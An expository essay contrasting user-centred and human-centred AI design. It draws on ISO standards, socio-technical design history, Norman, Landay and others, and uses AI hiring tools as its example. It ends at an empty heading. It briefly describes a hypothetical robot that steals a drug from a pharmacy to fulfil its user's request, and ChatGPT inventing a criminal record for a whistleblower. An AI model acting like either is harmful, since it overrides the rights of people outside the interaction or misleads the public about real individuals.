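# Human-Centred AI and User-Centred AI: How They Differ and What Human-AI Partnership Requires

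## What do "user", "stakeholder" and "human-centred" mean?

In user-centred AI, developers design a system around the needs and experience of the individuals who use it, and judge it by how well it serves them. In human-centred AI, developers also take responsibility for how the system affects people who never use it, communities and society, and for whether everyone affected can still understand, decide and act for themselves.

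Hiring software shows the difference. Workday, which sells personnel software, offers employers a tool called Candidate Skills Match. It compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The recruiter who reads the label is a user of the tool, while the applicant is not a user but may lose an interview because of it. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down for all of them, is suing the company over alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies the claims, which remain unproven, as The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* noted when the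 judge let the case proceed. Whether or not the claims are true, a tool of this kind could save a recruiter hours and please her while treating applicants unfairly, so the developer could not judge its fairness from her satisfaction.

### The design cycle and usability

The two approaches share a method. The standard account of it is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210:2019), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO reviewed the text in 2025 and confirmed it as current.

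Designers begin by studying the context of use, which covers who the users are, what they are trying to do, and their resources and surroundings. For a screening tool, they might sit with recruiters and record how the recruiters currently review applications. From this they derive requirements, for instance that a recruiter can see why an applicant was rated "low". They then produce designs, from rough mock-ups to working prototypes, and evaluate these against the requirements with usability tests, field reports and user surveys. Then they repeat the process. ISO considers it impossible to specify every detail of an interaction at the start, because many needs emerge only when users react to a possible solution.

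Much of the evaluation concerns usability, which ISO defines as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users reach their goals. For the recruiter, this means whether the shortlist contains the people she was looking for. Efficiency is the time, effort, money or materials she uses relative to the result. Satisfaction is the extent to which her physical, cognitive and emotional responses to the tool meet her needs and expectations.

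All three measures depend on the user's goals. If an employer included fairness to applicants in those goals, a tool that pushed older applicants down the list would score badly on effectiveness. But the applicants' interests would count only because the employer had adopted them. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning use an example from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen to distinguish usability from moral acceptability. A computer system tries to detect fraud in unemployment benefit applications by asking applicants many personal questions and checking their answers for inconsistencies. The system might score highly on usability, but some people would still find it unacceptable because it intrudes on applicants' privacy.

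### Users, stakeholders and affected persons

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) recount in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that research on human-computer interaction started from a single person directly interacting with a system and later widened its idea of "the user". The ISO standard defines a user as a "person who interacts with a system, product or service", and a note extends this to people who use the system's output and people who support the system, for example through maintenance. A hiring manager who only sees a printout of the system's shortlist is therefore a user, and so is the technician who maintains the software.

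Whether Mobley is a user or an affected person (someone whom a system affects but who does not operate it) depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system". He applied through Workday's platform, which makes him a user of its application forms, but he did not operate the matching tool or work with its output.

ISO defines a stakeholder as an individual or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system, or in its having characteristics that meet their needs and expectations. This definition covers the recruiter, the applicant, the employer and Workday.

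ISO defines human-centred design more narrowly than the name suggests, as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge from ergonomics and usability research. In a note, ISO explains that it chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" to emphasise that the standard also addresses impacts on stakeholders whom designers would not typically consider users. It adds that in practice the two terms are "often used synonymously", although the information-systems researcher Susan Gasson had argued in 2003 for keeping them apart. Readers who see "human-centred" in a paper or product announcement therefore have to check which people the developers studied. Definitions of human-centred AI also vary, and some leave much unspecified. *What is Human-Centered AI?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an approach that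 prioritises human needs, values and well-being, but does not specify whose needs come first when they conflict.

The body of the standard is uneven in the same way. Under its first principle, designers should identify all relevant stakeholder groups, including people whom the system's use can affect directly or indirectly. But the principle for evaluation is "user-centred evaluation", a term ISO says it uses because the evaluation takes the user's perspective. Its purpose is to reduce the risk that a system fails to meet "user or organizational needs". An applicant is neither a user of the matching tool nor part of the organisation that bought it. A team could therefore list applicants as stakeholders, run every user test that the principle calls for, and never ask an applicant to evaluate the tool.

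Value Sensitive Design, a method for considering human values throughout the design process, has terms for the people such a team would miss. Friedman and colleagues call those who interact with a computer system or its output direct stakeholders, and everyone else affected by its use indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders are roughly ISO's users, except that they can be organisations as well as persons; the indirect stakeholders who are people are affected persons. In Friedman and colleagues' example, designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the example to AI that helps physicians take clinical notes, where patients are affected by the notes but never use the AI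 themselves.

Asking indirect stakeholders can change a study's findings. In one study that Friedman and colleagues describe, researchers showed live video of the plaza outside on a large display in an office, to test whether it would benefit office workers as much as a window. People crossing the plaza appeared on the screen without knowing it. The researchers surveyed 750 of them, interviewed another 30, and asked the office workers some of the same questions. Men in the plaza were more likely than men in the office to object to the display of people's images, while women's answers did not differ between the two groups.

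It is hard to set a limit on who counts as an indirect stakeholder. The idea of a stakeholder comes from management theory, where the broad definition covers anyone who can affect an organisation's purpose or be affected by it. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) includes nation states, future generations, animals and nature among indirect stakeholders. Ajmani and colleagues object that such a loose concept allows absurd conclusions, such as giving the owners of for-profit prisons a seat in the design process. Ziems and colleagues accept that no formula decides whom to put first. They suggest that designers consider who has little voice in design decisions, who is most likely to be harmed, and who might benefit in unintended ways. This advice is usable, but designers still have to make the choice themselves.

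### Chatbots, agents and training on ratings

ISO's examples of interactive systems include office software, websites, vending machines, mobile phones and digital television. Today's AI differs from most of these in ways that matter here.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to write replies to almost any request. An agent is a large language model with access to tools. A person gives it a goal, and it works through the steps on its own. It may search, run code, send messages or fill in forms, and it checks the results. The person steps in occasionally or not at all.

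Developers also train these models on people's ratings of answers. In the basic version, the model writes several answers to the same request, annotators rank them, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those ranked highly. As Ziems and colleagues point out, the annotators' judgements supply the "human preferences" that a model learns, and the project managers and clients who direct the annotators' work often decide which values take priority. "Human" in this phrase therefore refers first to the annotators, who may or may not resemble the model's users. The interests of other people affected by the model are considered only if someone involved in this process thinks of them.

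General-purpose and adaptive systems make it harder to say who is at the centre. Usability depends on specified users with specified goals, and a general chatbot has neither. Ziems and colleagues mention students who want help with homework, professionals drafting reports, people looking for companionship or mental health support, and non-native speakers translating text. An adaptive system also changes after its designers have tested it. It may store what it learns about a user and answer her differently next month, in which case no single evaluation before release covers what she gets.

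Agents make "user" harder to define. Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent writes the advert, contacts candidates, answers their questions and rejects some of them, and at the end of the week the recruiter reads a summary. She has interacted with the agent twice, while the candidates have exchanged messages with it for days. Read literally, ISO's definition makes the candidates users too, although the agent is working towards the recruiter's goal. Interaction is therefore no longer a fair guide to whom the software serves, as it was with a word processor.

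AI can also affect the user's own choices. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States about generative AI, which produces text and other content. The recruiters believed that they had the final say. But the AI had often helped to define the job's requirements, written the criteria for scoring interviews and summarised the candidates' answers, so it had shaped the decision before anyone realised they were making one. Many had not freely chosen to use AI, because their superiors demanded it or they felt that they had to keep up with applicants who used it. These are the recollections of a small group, and interviews cannot show how many hiring decisions would have been different without AI.

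*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of influence in an experiment with 528 participants. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés and picked three candidates to interview, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were fictitious and no job was at stake, so 90% is not an estimate for real recruiting.

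### Agency and oversight

The recruiters in these studies risked losing human agency, which is people's ability to form their own goals, understand their situation, make decisions and act on them. Researchers often work with one part of this definition. Surati and colleagues study "behavioural agency", the capacity of a person or group to shape decision-making, and Wilson and colleagues write about autonomy, the capacity to act on one's own beliefs, values, motivations and reasons. The wider definition is useful because people can lose agency before they make a decision. A recruiter who rejects a candidate based on a summary that left out his best work has decided and acted without understanding the situation. The candidate also loses some agency if he can't find out why he keeps being rejected and so can't do anything about it. In *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*,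 Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that harms from discrimination and harms to autonomy can reinforce each other in hiring.

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system, correct or stop it, and answer for its results. A common form is the "human in the loop", a person who can review or alter the AI's decisions before they take effect. This person can have the formal power to overrule the system yet exercise very little agency, as did the participants in the résumé experiment, who made every final decision.

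The Workday case depends partly on how much that last word matters. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in filings of 10 November 2026 the company called itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, and that for most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. When the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed that claim to go forward as a group action in May 2025, it held that Mobley's theory did not require the software to reject anyone automatically. At that stage, it was enough to allege that the AI takes part in the decision. Judge Rita Lin will hear Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.

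## Why was human-centred design set apart from user-centred design?

Human-centred design was set apart from user-centred design mainly over how early designers settle on the problem to solve. Gasson (2003), in *Human-Centered Vs. User-Centered Approaches to Information System Design*, argued that developers who use user-centred methods take the problem as given. Somebody has already decided that the organisation needs a certain kind of computer system, and the developers work out how to make it usable. Gasson calls this "problem closure". In human-centred design, people first ask what they should build and how the work around it should change.

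One of Gasson's examples comes from a 1983 study of factory automation. A company wanted to buy a system that would let its shop-floor workers control the manufacturing process, but found that nobody sold one. The designers of existing systems had assumed that managers wanted to take control away from workers, so they built them to stop workers "tampering" with production settings. Usability tests would not have exposed this assumption, because the designers had decided who controlled the process before any test began. Workers might still have found the systems quick and pleasant for the tasks they were allowed to do.

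Gasson compares such decisions to the hum of a refrigerator. Everyone knows that refrigerators hum, so no one questions the cooling technology that causes the hum.

Gasson draws six tenets of human-centred design from earlier research. Designers should build flexible systems that people can use to shape and manage their own work. They should question shared expectations of what a technology will be like, since the expectations and the technology shape each other. They should not put computerised information processing ahead of people and the ways people work together. They should ask "What should be produced?" as well as "What can be produced?", so that they consider what is socially desirable as well as what is feasible. They should leave room for tacit knowledge, the skill and experience that people cannot easily write down, because the explicit rules in a computer system are useless without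 it. They should avoid separating planning from doing, since workers who only carry out other people's plans lose skills and cannot cope when something unusual happens.

### Coal mines, offices and machine shops

All six tenets concern people at work, and much of the thinking behind them began in British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that in about 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute in London, revisited the Yorkshire colliery where he had worked. Mechanisation had generally split miners' work into single-task jobs, which supervisors coordinated. But in one new seam, the miners worked in groups that swapped jobs and shifts among themselves with very little supervision, as they had adapted a practice from before mechanisation. Absences and accidents were infrequent, and productivity was high.

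Trist concluded that machinery did not have to determine how people worked. He proposed treating a workplace as a sociotechnical system, in which the social organisation and the technology shape each other, and designing for the best match between them. His colleague Fred Emery added the principle that workers should have more skills than they need on a normal day, so that a group can cope with surprises.

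A later study in Durham measured the difference. Self-organising groups of 40 to 50 men produced 25% more coal, at lower cost, than men on a coal face with similar conditions, equipment and personnel but conventional jobs. Accidents, sickness and absence fell by half. The study used only one coal face for comparison, and Trist both researched and advocated the new arrangement. But the equipment was similar, so it cannot explain the gap. The National Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it did not spread the method, because it was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not want to disturb its relations with the union.

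Enid Mumford applied socio-technical design to office computers. As Mumford (2006) recounts in *The story of socio-technical design*, most of her projects in the 1970s involved clerical staff whose employers were introducing systems for invoicing, stock control and sales accounts. The future users helped to redesign their own jobs and departments, and in later projects systems analysts served as their technical advisers. The aim was "joint optimisation", which meant giving people's needs and the technology equal weight whenever possible. Employers had wanted contented staff while labour was scarce, but interest faded in the 1980s when recession ended the shortages and they turned to cutting costs. Gasson objects that Mumford's method dealt almost entirely with the organisation of work and treated technology as if designers could configure it to suit any arrangement.

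Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer who worked in Britain, worried about how computers affected workers' skills. In *Human Centred Systems* (Cooley, 1987), he describes a design package called HARNESS, which let architects arrange ready-made building elements on a screen but not change them. Architects told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work, because employers thought they had lost their skills. This evidence is second-hand, and Cooley called for research into whether the problem was computer-aided design or the way employers used it.

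He also described an alternative to the usual way of running machine tools, in which a programmer wrote symbolic commands to control a lathe. With "part programming by doing", a skilled machinist would turn a crank or move a joystick while watching the workpiece on a display, and the computer would take its instructions from those movements. The employer would still need the machinist's skill, and the machinist could use it without learning a programming language. Cooley reported that large corporations and funding bodies had shown little enthusiasm for the idea.

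Gill (2016), in *Architect or Bee?*, traces the British human-centred movement to the Lucas Workers' Plan of 1976, of which Cooley was the architect. With Cooley's support, Gill launched the journal *AI & Society* in 1986, subtitled "Journal of human-centred systems". Writers on AI were therefore using the phrase "human-centred" decades before today's chatbots.

Miners, clerks and machinists all operate the technology in question, so they are users even by ISO's definition. These writers wanted designers to consider the parts of a user's life that usability leaves out, such as skill, control over the work and a say in what the employer installs. They wrote much less about affected persons such as job applicants.

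### Gasson's verdict on four methods

By 2003, developers could choose among several methods meant to take users seriously. Gasson compared each method's intended focus with its focus in practice.

| Method | Intended focus | Actual focus, according to Gasson |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | Exploring and negotiating an unclear problem with stakeholders | Technical requirements, discussed with representatives whom managers choose for political reasons |
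| Interaction design | How computers could support people's work | An individual user and a product, on the assumption that users agree about its goals |
| Use-cases | Business processes and users' interactions with the planned system | Formal rules for processing information, with no opportunity to redefine goals |
| Agile development | Adapting the design as developers learn from users | Technical prototypes based on individual users' scenarios |

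In participatory design, stakeholders negotiate over a prototype. Gasson considers this approach the most human-centred of the four, and blames its failures on unequal power. Managers set the limits of the project and often choose participants who will comply over those who understand the work. The technical staff then decide which alternatives to show the participants, and may treat their views as comments on the interface.

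Interaction designers study how people will work with a product, which Gasson sees as an advance on studying screens alone. But they start from the product and need clear goals, whereas in an organisation many goals emerge only as the design proceeds.

A use-case describes how a type of user interacts with a system. For a cash withdrawal, it includes checking the account balance and, in some cases, the credit limit. Designers mostly imagine these interactions or base them on short interviews, so they miss needs that users do not put into words. Designers also have to know roughly what the system will be before they can describe anyone using it.

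Agile developers work in short cycles and expect their goals to change. In Extreme Programming, one agile method, a user and a pair of programmers write a short scenario, the programmers turn it into a prototype, and the user tries it and suggests more scenarios. Gasson approves of the willingness to learn but objects that the developers consult very few users and start out intending to build software. Nobody in this process is responsible for finding out whether the organisation's real problem is something other than its software.

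Gasson drew these conclusions mainly from reviewing published work, so they describe tendencies but do not establish how often projects go wrong in these ways.

### The dual-cycle model

Gasson's alternative has two linked cycles. During inquiry (steps 1 to 4), stakeholders explore the problem. During implementation (steps 5 to 8), they choose a solution and put it into practice.

1. Stakeholders agree on goals for changing both the organisation and its information system.
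2. One of them, who knows the area of work, drafts a new process on paper, including what the computer should do in it. The others criticise and refine the draft.
3. The group defines the changes it wants to the work and the purpose of the computer system. If the goals are clear and everyone agrees on them, the group moves to step 5.
4. If not, members explore what is possible and what stands in the way, each from the viewpoint of their own work. They revise the goals and return to step 1.
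5. The group reviews the goals, along with scenarios of how people will use the system.
6. It settles the requirements and the physical form of the system.
7. Individual members take charge of building the system and changing the work.
8. Stakeholders evaluate the results against their goals. They then either put the changes into operation or return to step 3.

The model came from a longitudinal study of a design project at a midsize engineering company. The groups that the new system would affect suggested representatives, who met regularly. One early idea was a system that would track people and chase them with reminders to complete their sections of a document. As the representatives learned about each other's work, they quietly dropped the idea, agreeing that they did not want "this big snake that runs through the whole company". A usability test could have shown whether the reminders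 were clear, but not whether there should be reminders at all.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Gasson refined the model with other case studies and calls it "an optimal way" to combine inquiry with design, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. A close study of one company can show that such a process is workable and how people's goals change along the way. Gasson did not compare it with a similar project that used ordinary user-centred methods, so the study can't show that the company ended up with a better system than those methods would have produced. The participants agreed that the design met their needs, which is encouraging, although people can also agree on a poor design.

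The stakeholders in that study also came from within the organisation, and none of the eight steps is about finding people outside it. An employer that followed the same steps before buying screening software might bring together recruiters, hiring managers and the IT department, but no applicants. Yet applicants fit Gasson's description of stakeholders as the "victims and beneficiaries" of a system, a phrase borrowed from the systems theorist Peter Checkland.

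Many designers would reply that good user research already covers context and purpose. Gorichanaz (2024) notes in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris* that Gould and Lewis called in 1985 for an early focus on users and their tasks, and that ISO's design cycle begins with the context of use. *More from "The Don" Norman* (2005), a post on the design blog peterme.com, describes user-centred design as an effort to understand people's circumstances and what they are trying to do, usually through field research. The post concedes that such research shows a person at only one moment.

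This is a fair reply to the charge that user-centred designers ignore context. But it leaves open whether anyone has to act on what the researchers find, and an earlier case shows why that matters. *The Reality of User-Centered Design* (Gasson, 1999) describes a project at a British university to build a computer-based learning system. The plan included surveys, field studies and usability tests, and two organisational psychologists were to work with two technical developers.

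The senior developer stopped cooperating with the psychologist who was studying users' needs. She wrote a list of requirements based on field studies and student interviews. He wrote a rival specification that ignored the field studies, and she resigned. The developers came to call her successors "flower arrangers" and made one major design decision without consulting them, though they listened to a doctoral student and a professor who happened to be in the office. The project ended after two of its planned three years, when its director could not raise more money.

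Gasson interviewed only five members of the team, as the project was closing, and one developer who had left refused to take part. Even so, the case complicates the later argument, because the team had a sound user-centred plan and did not follow it. The failure is therefore better evidence about power within the team than about the method. The dual-cycle model might not have prevented it either. In the engineering company, the stakeholders handed the technical work to the IT manager, and under the model they would check the results only in step 8, which would have left a developer plenty of time to ignore them.

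Gasson also accepts that user-centred methods suit the computer-based part of a solution when stakeholders agree on a well-defined problem that known technology can solve. A team would then use the human-centred process to decide what to build, and user-centred methods to build it well.

### Designing for activities

Liam Bannon, who studied how people use computers in cooperative work, reached a similar position in a different way. In *'Human-centred' computing*, Bannon takes the term to mean more than "considering the user" and says designers should begin by understanding people and their practices. When people struggle with a computer, Bannon blames designers who have not understood the work, where others might blame the users' lack of computer knowledge. The remedy is to watch how people actually do their jobs, since the people who design a business process seldom carry it out.

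Bannon viewed participatory design more favourably than Gasson did and recommended it as a way to ensure that designs meet people's needs. He also advised developers not to count on advances in machine intelligence. He thought computers should collect and present information and people should interpret it. That division no longer describes the technology, because a language model that summarises an interview has interpreted it before the recruiter starts reading.

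Don Norman, one of the best-known advocates of designing around people, argued in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (Norman, 2005) that designers should centre their work on activities rather than on people. An activity is a set of related tasks. Catching up on the day's correspondence, for example, is an activity that includes replying to emails, looking things up and checking a calendar. Designers who test one screen at a time can make every screen clear and still support the whole sequence of tasks badly.

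Norman also argued that a product that suits one group closely may suit others less. People change as they gain experience, he added, so a design that fits a beginner may soon frustrate her. Companies that grant every request, he said, end up with complicated, incoherent software. He wanted a strong designer who could turn requests down, and gave the example of Southwest Airlines, which at the time kept fares low and turnarounds fast by refusing passengers reserved seats.

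Norman's best-known examples are tools to which people have adapted themselves. The violin takes years to learn and would fail any human-centred review, yet it succeeds because players can understand how the strings produce the sound. Norman also notes that violinists commonly suffer repetitive strain injuries, so a tool can serve an activity very well and still hurt the person doing it. Another of his examples is the clock. He says universities teach in one-hour periods because this makes scheduling easier, not because it is good for education. Norman takes this as evidence that people adapt to technology, but Cooley might have used it to argue that they should not always have to.

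The examples are also all successes, chosen after the fact. Norman admits that designers who follow their own vision produce great failures too, but he doesn't say how many of each there are.

The essay provoked such a strong reaction that Norman wrote a clarification, *HCD harmful?*, denying that he had renounced his earlier views. He explained that human-centred design had become too narrow in practice, with too much page-by-page analysis and too many invented user profiles. The peterme.com post pointed out that most designers called the approach he was attacking "user-centred design". On that reading, Norman and Gasson were criticising much the same approach, but Gasson wanted stakeholders to negotiate what to build, while Norman wanted a designer with the authority to overrule them.

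### From human to humanity

By 2023, Norman had changed the name of what he advocated to "humanity-centered design." *Humanity-Centered versus Human-Centered Design* (Norman, 2023) explains that "human-centered" dates from the late 1980s, when designers thought mainly about the individuals who would use a product. Norman lists four principles of that earlier approach: solve the root problem, not just its symptoms; focus on people; consider the whole system; and keep testing and refining. He argues that these principles neglect sustainability, inequity and bias, and that designers who follow them usually concentrate on immediate issues.

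Humanity-centred design extends the framework to all living things and the physical environment. Designers should also look years or decades ahead, because some of the worst effects take that long to appear. Norman adds a fifth principle, that professionals should design with communities and, as far as possible, support the communities' own designs. Designers, who in 2005 were supposed to overrule users, are now supposed to help them carry out their own plans.

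The first of the four principles weakens a simple version of Gasson's contrast. A designer who looks for the root problem has not accepted the client's account of it, so at least some designers who were human-centred in Norman's older, narrower sense were already doing what Gasson found missing.

The wider scope also creates difficulties. Norman's five principles include no rule for resolving conflicts between the interests of a community and an ecosystem, or between those of people now and people decades from now. Gorichanaz thinks designing for all of humanity risks hubris and proposes a humbler approach, associated with the architect Christopher Alexander, in which designers work piecemeal and build on patterns.

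## How far beyond the user does human-centred AI reach?

Norman's "all living things" is about as wide as the scope of design can get. Most writers on human-centred AI choose a scope between that and the individual user, but they disagree about how wide it should be. The choice matters in practice because developers rarely discover harm to people they have not studied.

There are many versions of human-centred AI. Ryan (2025), in *We’re only human after all*, counted more than 1,600 academic texts that use the approach and 27 universities with laboratories for it. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, found no consensus on what makes AI human-centred and proposed 26 attributes, grouped under ethical foundations, usability, emotional and cognitive dimensions, and personalisation.

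### Landay's three levels

James Landay, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford HAI, argues in *'AI For Good' Isn’t Good Enough* (2023) that AI development must be "user-centered, community-centered, and societally-centered" to be truly human-centred.

Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) reports how Landay applied human-centred AI to self-driving cars at three levels. At the user level, designers work out what the person in the car needs to see on the console. At the community level, they make sure from the start that the car works with cyclists, pedestrians and other people who are not driving. At the societal level, they ask transport experts what will happen to a city when many people own such cars. Landay cited a Texas study that predicted worse congestion, because people would move farther from their jobs and commute by car. He asked whether,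 if so, the money should go into public transport instead.

The congestion in this example arises partly because the car works well for its users. People accept a longer commute because the car has made commuting easier, so better user testing would not solve the problem and might add to it. However, the Texas result is a forecast, and people may not move as the researchers expected.

The levels also call for different methods. Stanford HAI's *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (2024), an announcement for a later version of Landay's talk, pairs the user level with repeated user tests, the community level with participatory design, and the societal level with forecasts of a system's effects throughout the project. These methods are not equally reliable, because a team can test a console with drivers this week and fix it next week, but may wait ten years to learn whether a forecast about commuting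 was right. Landay accepts that the wider levels are hard, and says in MBZUAI's *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025), an article by a university in Abu Dhabi where he spoke, that the search for suitable design processes is in its "really early days". He advises developers to start with the community just beyond their direct users.

Landay has applied the same criticism to his own field of research, buildings that use AI to monitor and improve their occupants' well-being. The data could come from the building, people's own devices and self-reports. Slides for a lecture, *“AI for Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (Landay, 2025), list the privacy precautions: researchers consult stakeholders, secure the data and study only people who have opted in. Landay then objects that "this is only user-centered". Residents can opt in, but a courier who walks through the lobby has not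 consented. Landay also lists visitors, food vendors working outside, and people with invisible disabilities that they do not want to disclose. At the level of society, he asks who has access to such expensive buildings.

Employers and other organisations do not fit neatly into the three levels. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) places them on a "meso" level, between the individual's workspace and society, and argues that good interaction design achieves little unless the organisation changes its practices to support it. For example, a casino that Jodi Forlizzi studied with the labour union Unite Here replaced its bartenders with automated systems. According to Stanford HAI's 2022 article, the cocktail servers then complained that the drinks were poor, the machine was slow, they had to send in smaller orders to avoid contamination, and they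 earned less in tips. ISO would count the servers as users because they worked with the machine's output. But a usability test of the ordering screen would probably not have covered their tips, which depended on how the casino had arranged the work around the machine.

### Riedl's larger system of people

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave an earlier and much-quoted definition in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019). He describes human-centred AI as a perspective in which designers remember that algorithms are "part of a larger system consisting of humans", including users, operators, clients and others close by. He divides human-centred AI into two capacities. AI systems should understand people, including their social and cultural norms, and they should help people understand AI systems.

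Riedl illustrates the first capacity with a robot that a sick person sends to a pharmacy to fetch a prescription drug quickly. The robot goes behind the counter, takes the drug and returns. It has done what its user asked as quickly as possible and at no cost, but it has robbed the pharmacy. Riedl calls this a commonsense failure, in which the person leaves part of the goal unstated because anyone from the same society would know it.

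Harrison and Riedl addressed this problem in 2016 by training software agents on written stories and rewarding them for staying close to the usual course of events in those stories. Since people in stories generally pay at a pharmacy, an agent learned to pay without anyone having to define stealing for it, even though stealing was faster and cheaper.

The method protects an affected person, the pharmacist, without anyone having to consult him, but it works because practically everyone agrees that customers should pay. Hiring is a harder case. Riedl notes that stories also reveal their authors' social and cultural biases, so an agent that learned from accounts of how employers usually hire could pick up the employers' prejudices as well as their social norms.

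The second capacity is about explanation. When an AI system does something unexpected, Riedl says, non-experts mostly want a "remedy", meaning a way to correct the failure or obtain compensation, and they first need to know what went wrong. A rejected applicant needs a remedy at least as much as a recruiter does, yet Riedl writes about remedies for users and defines fairness as equal treatment of "all users". His definition of human-centred AI takes in a whole system of people, but both capacities concern direct interaction between a person and an AI system. The applicant may never use the software that rated him, and so have no chance to ask it for an explanation.

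### Citizens as well as users

*Human-centricity in AI governance* (Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues, 2023) combines user-, community- and society-centred perspectives, much as Landay does. But while Landay wants developers to recruit social scientists, lawyers, doctors and community members to their teams, Sigfrids and colleagues want governments to involve citizens in decisions about what technology companies may do and how public services use AI. They also criticise policy documents for borrowing the idea of human-centred design without adapting it to government.

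They object to the word "user" because it narrows what people can be asked. Someone consulted as a user of a benefits website can comment on its forms. As a citizen, she might also have views on whether the state should use AI to assess benefits, who owns the data and how the computing affects the environment.

Sigfrids and colleagues cite vTaiwan, a consultation process launched in 2014 in which citizens and the Taiwanese government use online tools to develop digital legislation together. Issues pass through stages of proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Hsiao and colleagues reported in 2018 that 26 national issues had gone through the process and that more than 80% had led to decisive government action. This is good evidence that large consultations can lead to government action, but it does not establish that the government did what most participants wanted or that the laws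 were better as a result. In Iceland, citizens helped write a draft constitution in 2011, but it never became law. Participation seems to need an institution prepared to act on what people decide.

### When "human-centred" means "user-centred"

Sigfrids and colleagues call the older tradition of human-centred design "user-centeredness" to distinguish it clearly from human-centred AI. By contrast, Wang, Cooper and Eby (2024), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, use "human-centred" for the narrow approach and introduce "social-centred" for the wide one.

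They compare the two on five dimensions. Human-centred AI, in their sense, analyses individuals and considers direct users. It focuses on the interaction between a person and an AI system, uses user-centred techniques to find and reduce faults such as bias, and looks mostly at the short term. Social-centred AI analyses organisations and society, and considers indirect as well as direct users. It focuses on how people treat each other and deal with institutions such as the law or higher education. It uses ethnography (close observation of how people live and work), participatory methods and large-scale quantitative studies, and covers the short and long term.

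The "human-centred AI" that Wang and colleagues criticise is roughly what Sigfrids and colleagues call user-centred, and their "social-centred AI" covers much of what Landay calls human-centred. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that definitions vary and quote Landay's three levels, but they find that machine-learning researchers have little guidance on how to take social impact into account and therefore fall back on studying individuals. The two sides largely agree about what developers should do, although their labels suggest otherwise.

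Wang and colleagues trace the focus on individuals partly to machine learning's ties with psychology, cognitive science and neuroscience, which mostly study individuals. Individual feedback is also convenient. Early users of ChatGPT could rate an answer with a thumb up or down and say whether a second attempt was better, worse or the same. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, used feedback on false answers to make its next model, GPT-4, less likely to give them. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, it also had more than 50 outside experts probe the model for faults. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's published documentation dealt far more with improving the model for individual users than with effects on society.

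A rating button can't help someone who isn't in the conversation. In November 2022, voters told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT was linking him to a foreign bribery scandal. When asked about it, the chatbot produced a false account in which Hood had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to prison. He was actually the whistleblower who had alerted the authorities. Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice, the first step towards suing for defamation. The company rejected the claim, and Hood eventually dropped it. Prompts that named him began to return an error message, but questions about the scandal could still produce false statements about his role.

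The way institutions responded to ChatGPT also affected people who did not use it. Two months after the launch, OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text. It recognised only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of text written by people. OpenAI warned that the tool was not fully reliable, but a teacher who trusted it could have accused a student who had never opened ChatGPT.

Wang and colleagues suggest that AI companies bring in social scientists and affected communities before they decide what to build. They also propose releasing a system first to groups it is likely to affect heavily, as in a drug trial, and studying how people use it in real settings. They concede that researchers would still choose which communities take part and on what terms. Gasson found the same weakness in participatory design, where managers picked the representatives.

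| | User-centred AI | Riedl | Landay | Sigfrids and colleagues | Wang and colleagues' "social-centred AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A user and a system | An AI system and the people around it | User, community and society | Society and its public institutions | Groups, organisations and institutions |
| Who counts | Users | Users, operators, clients and people nearby | Users, other people affected, and society | Citizens and affected communities, with regard for nature | Direct and indirect users |
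| Aim | A usable, satisfying system | Mutual understanding between people and AI | A positive effect at all three levels | Human flourishing and the common good | A fairer distribution of benefits and harms |
| Methods | User tests and feedback | Models of social norms; explanations | User tests, participatory design and forecasts | Public consultation and deliberation | Ethnography, participatory methods and large-scale data analysis |
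| Time horizon | Mostly short | Not specified | The whole project, with forecasts beyond it | Short and long | Short and long |
| Who decides | Developers and their clients | Developers, by implication | Mixed teams that include community members | Public authorities together with citizens | AI companies, advised by social scientists and communities |

The accounts differ most on who makes the decisions. For hiring software, for example, several would require talking to job applicants, but only Sigfrids and colleagues would give the public a formal role in deciding whether employers may use it.

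### A worked example

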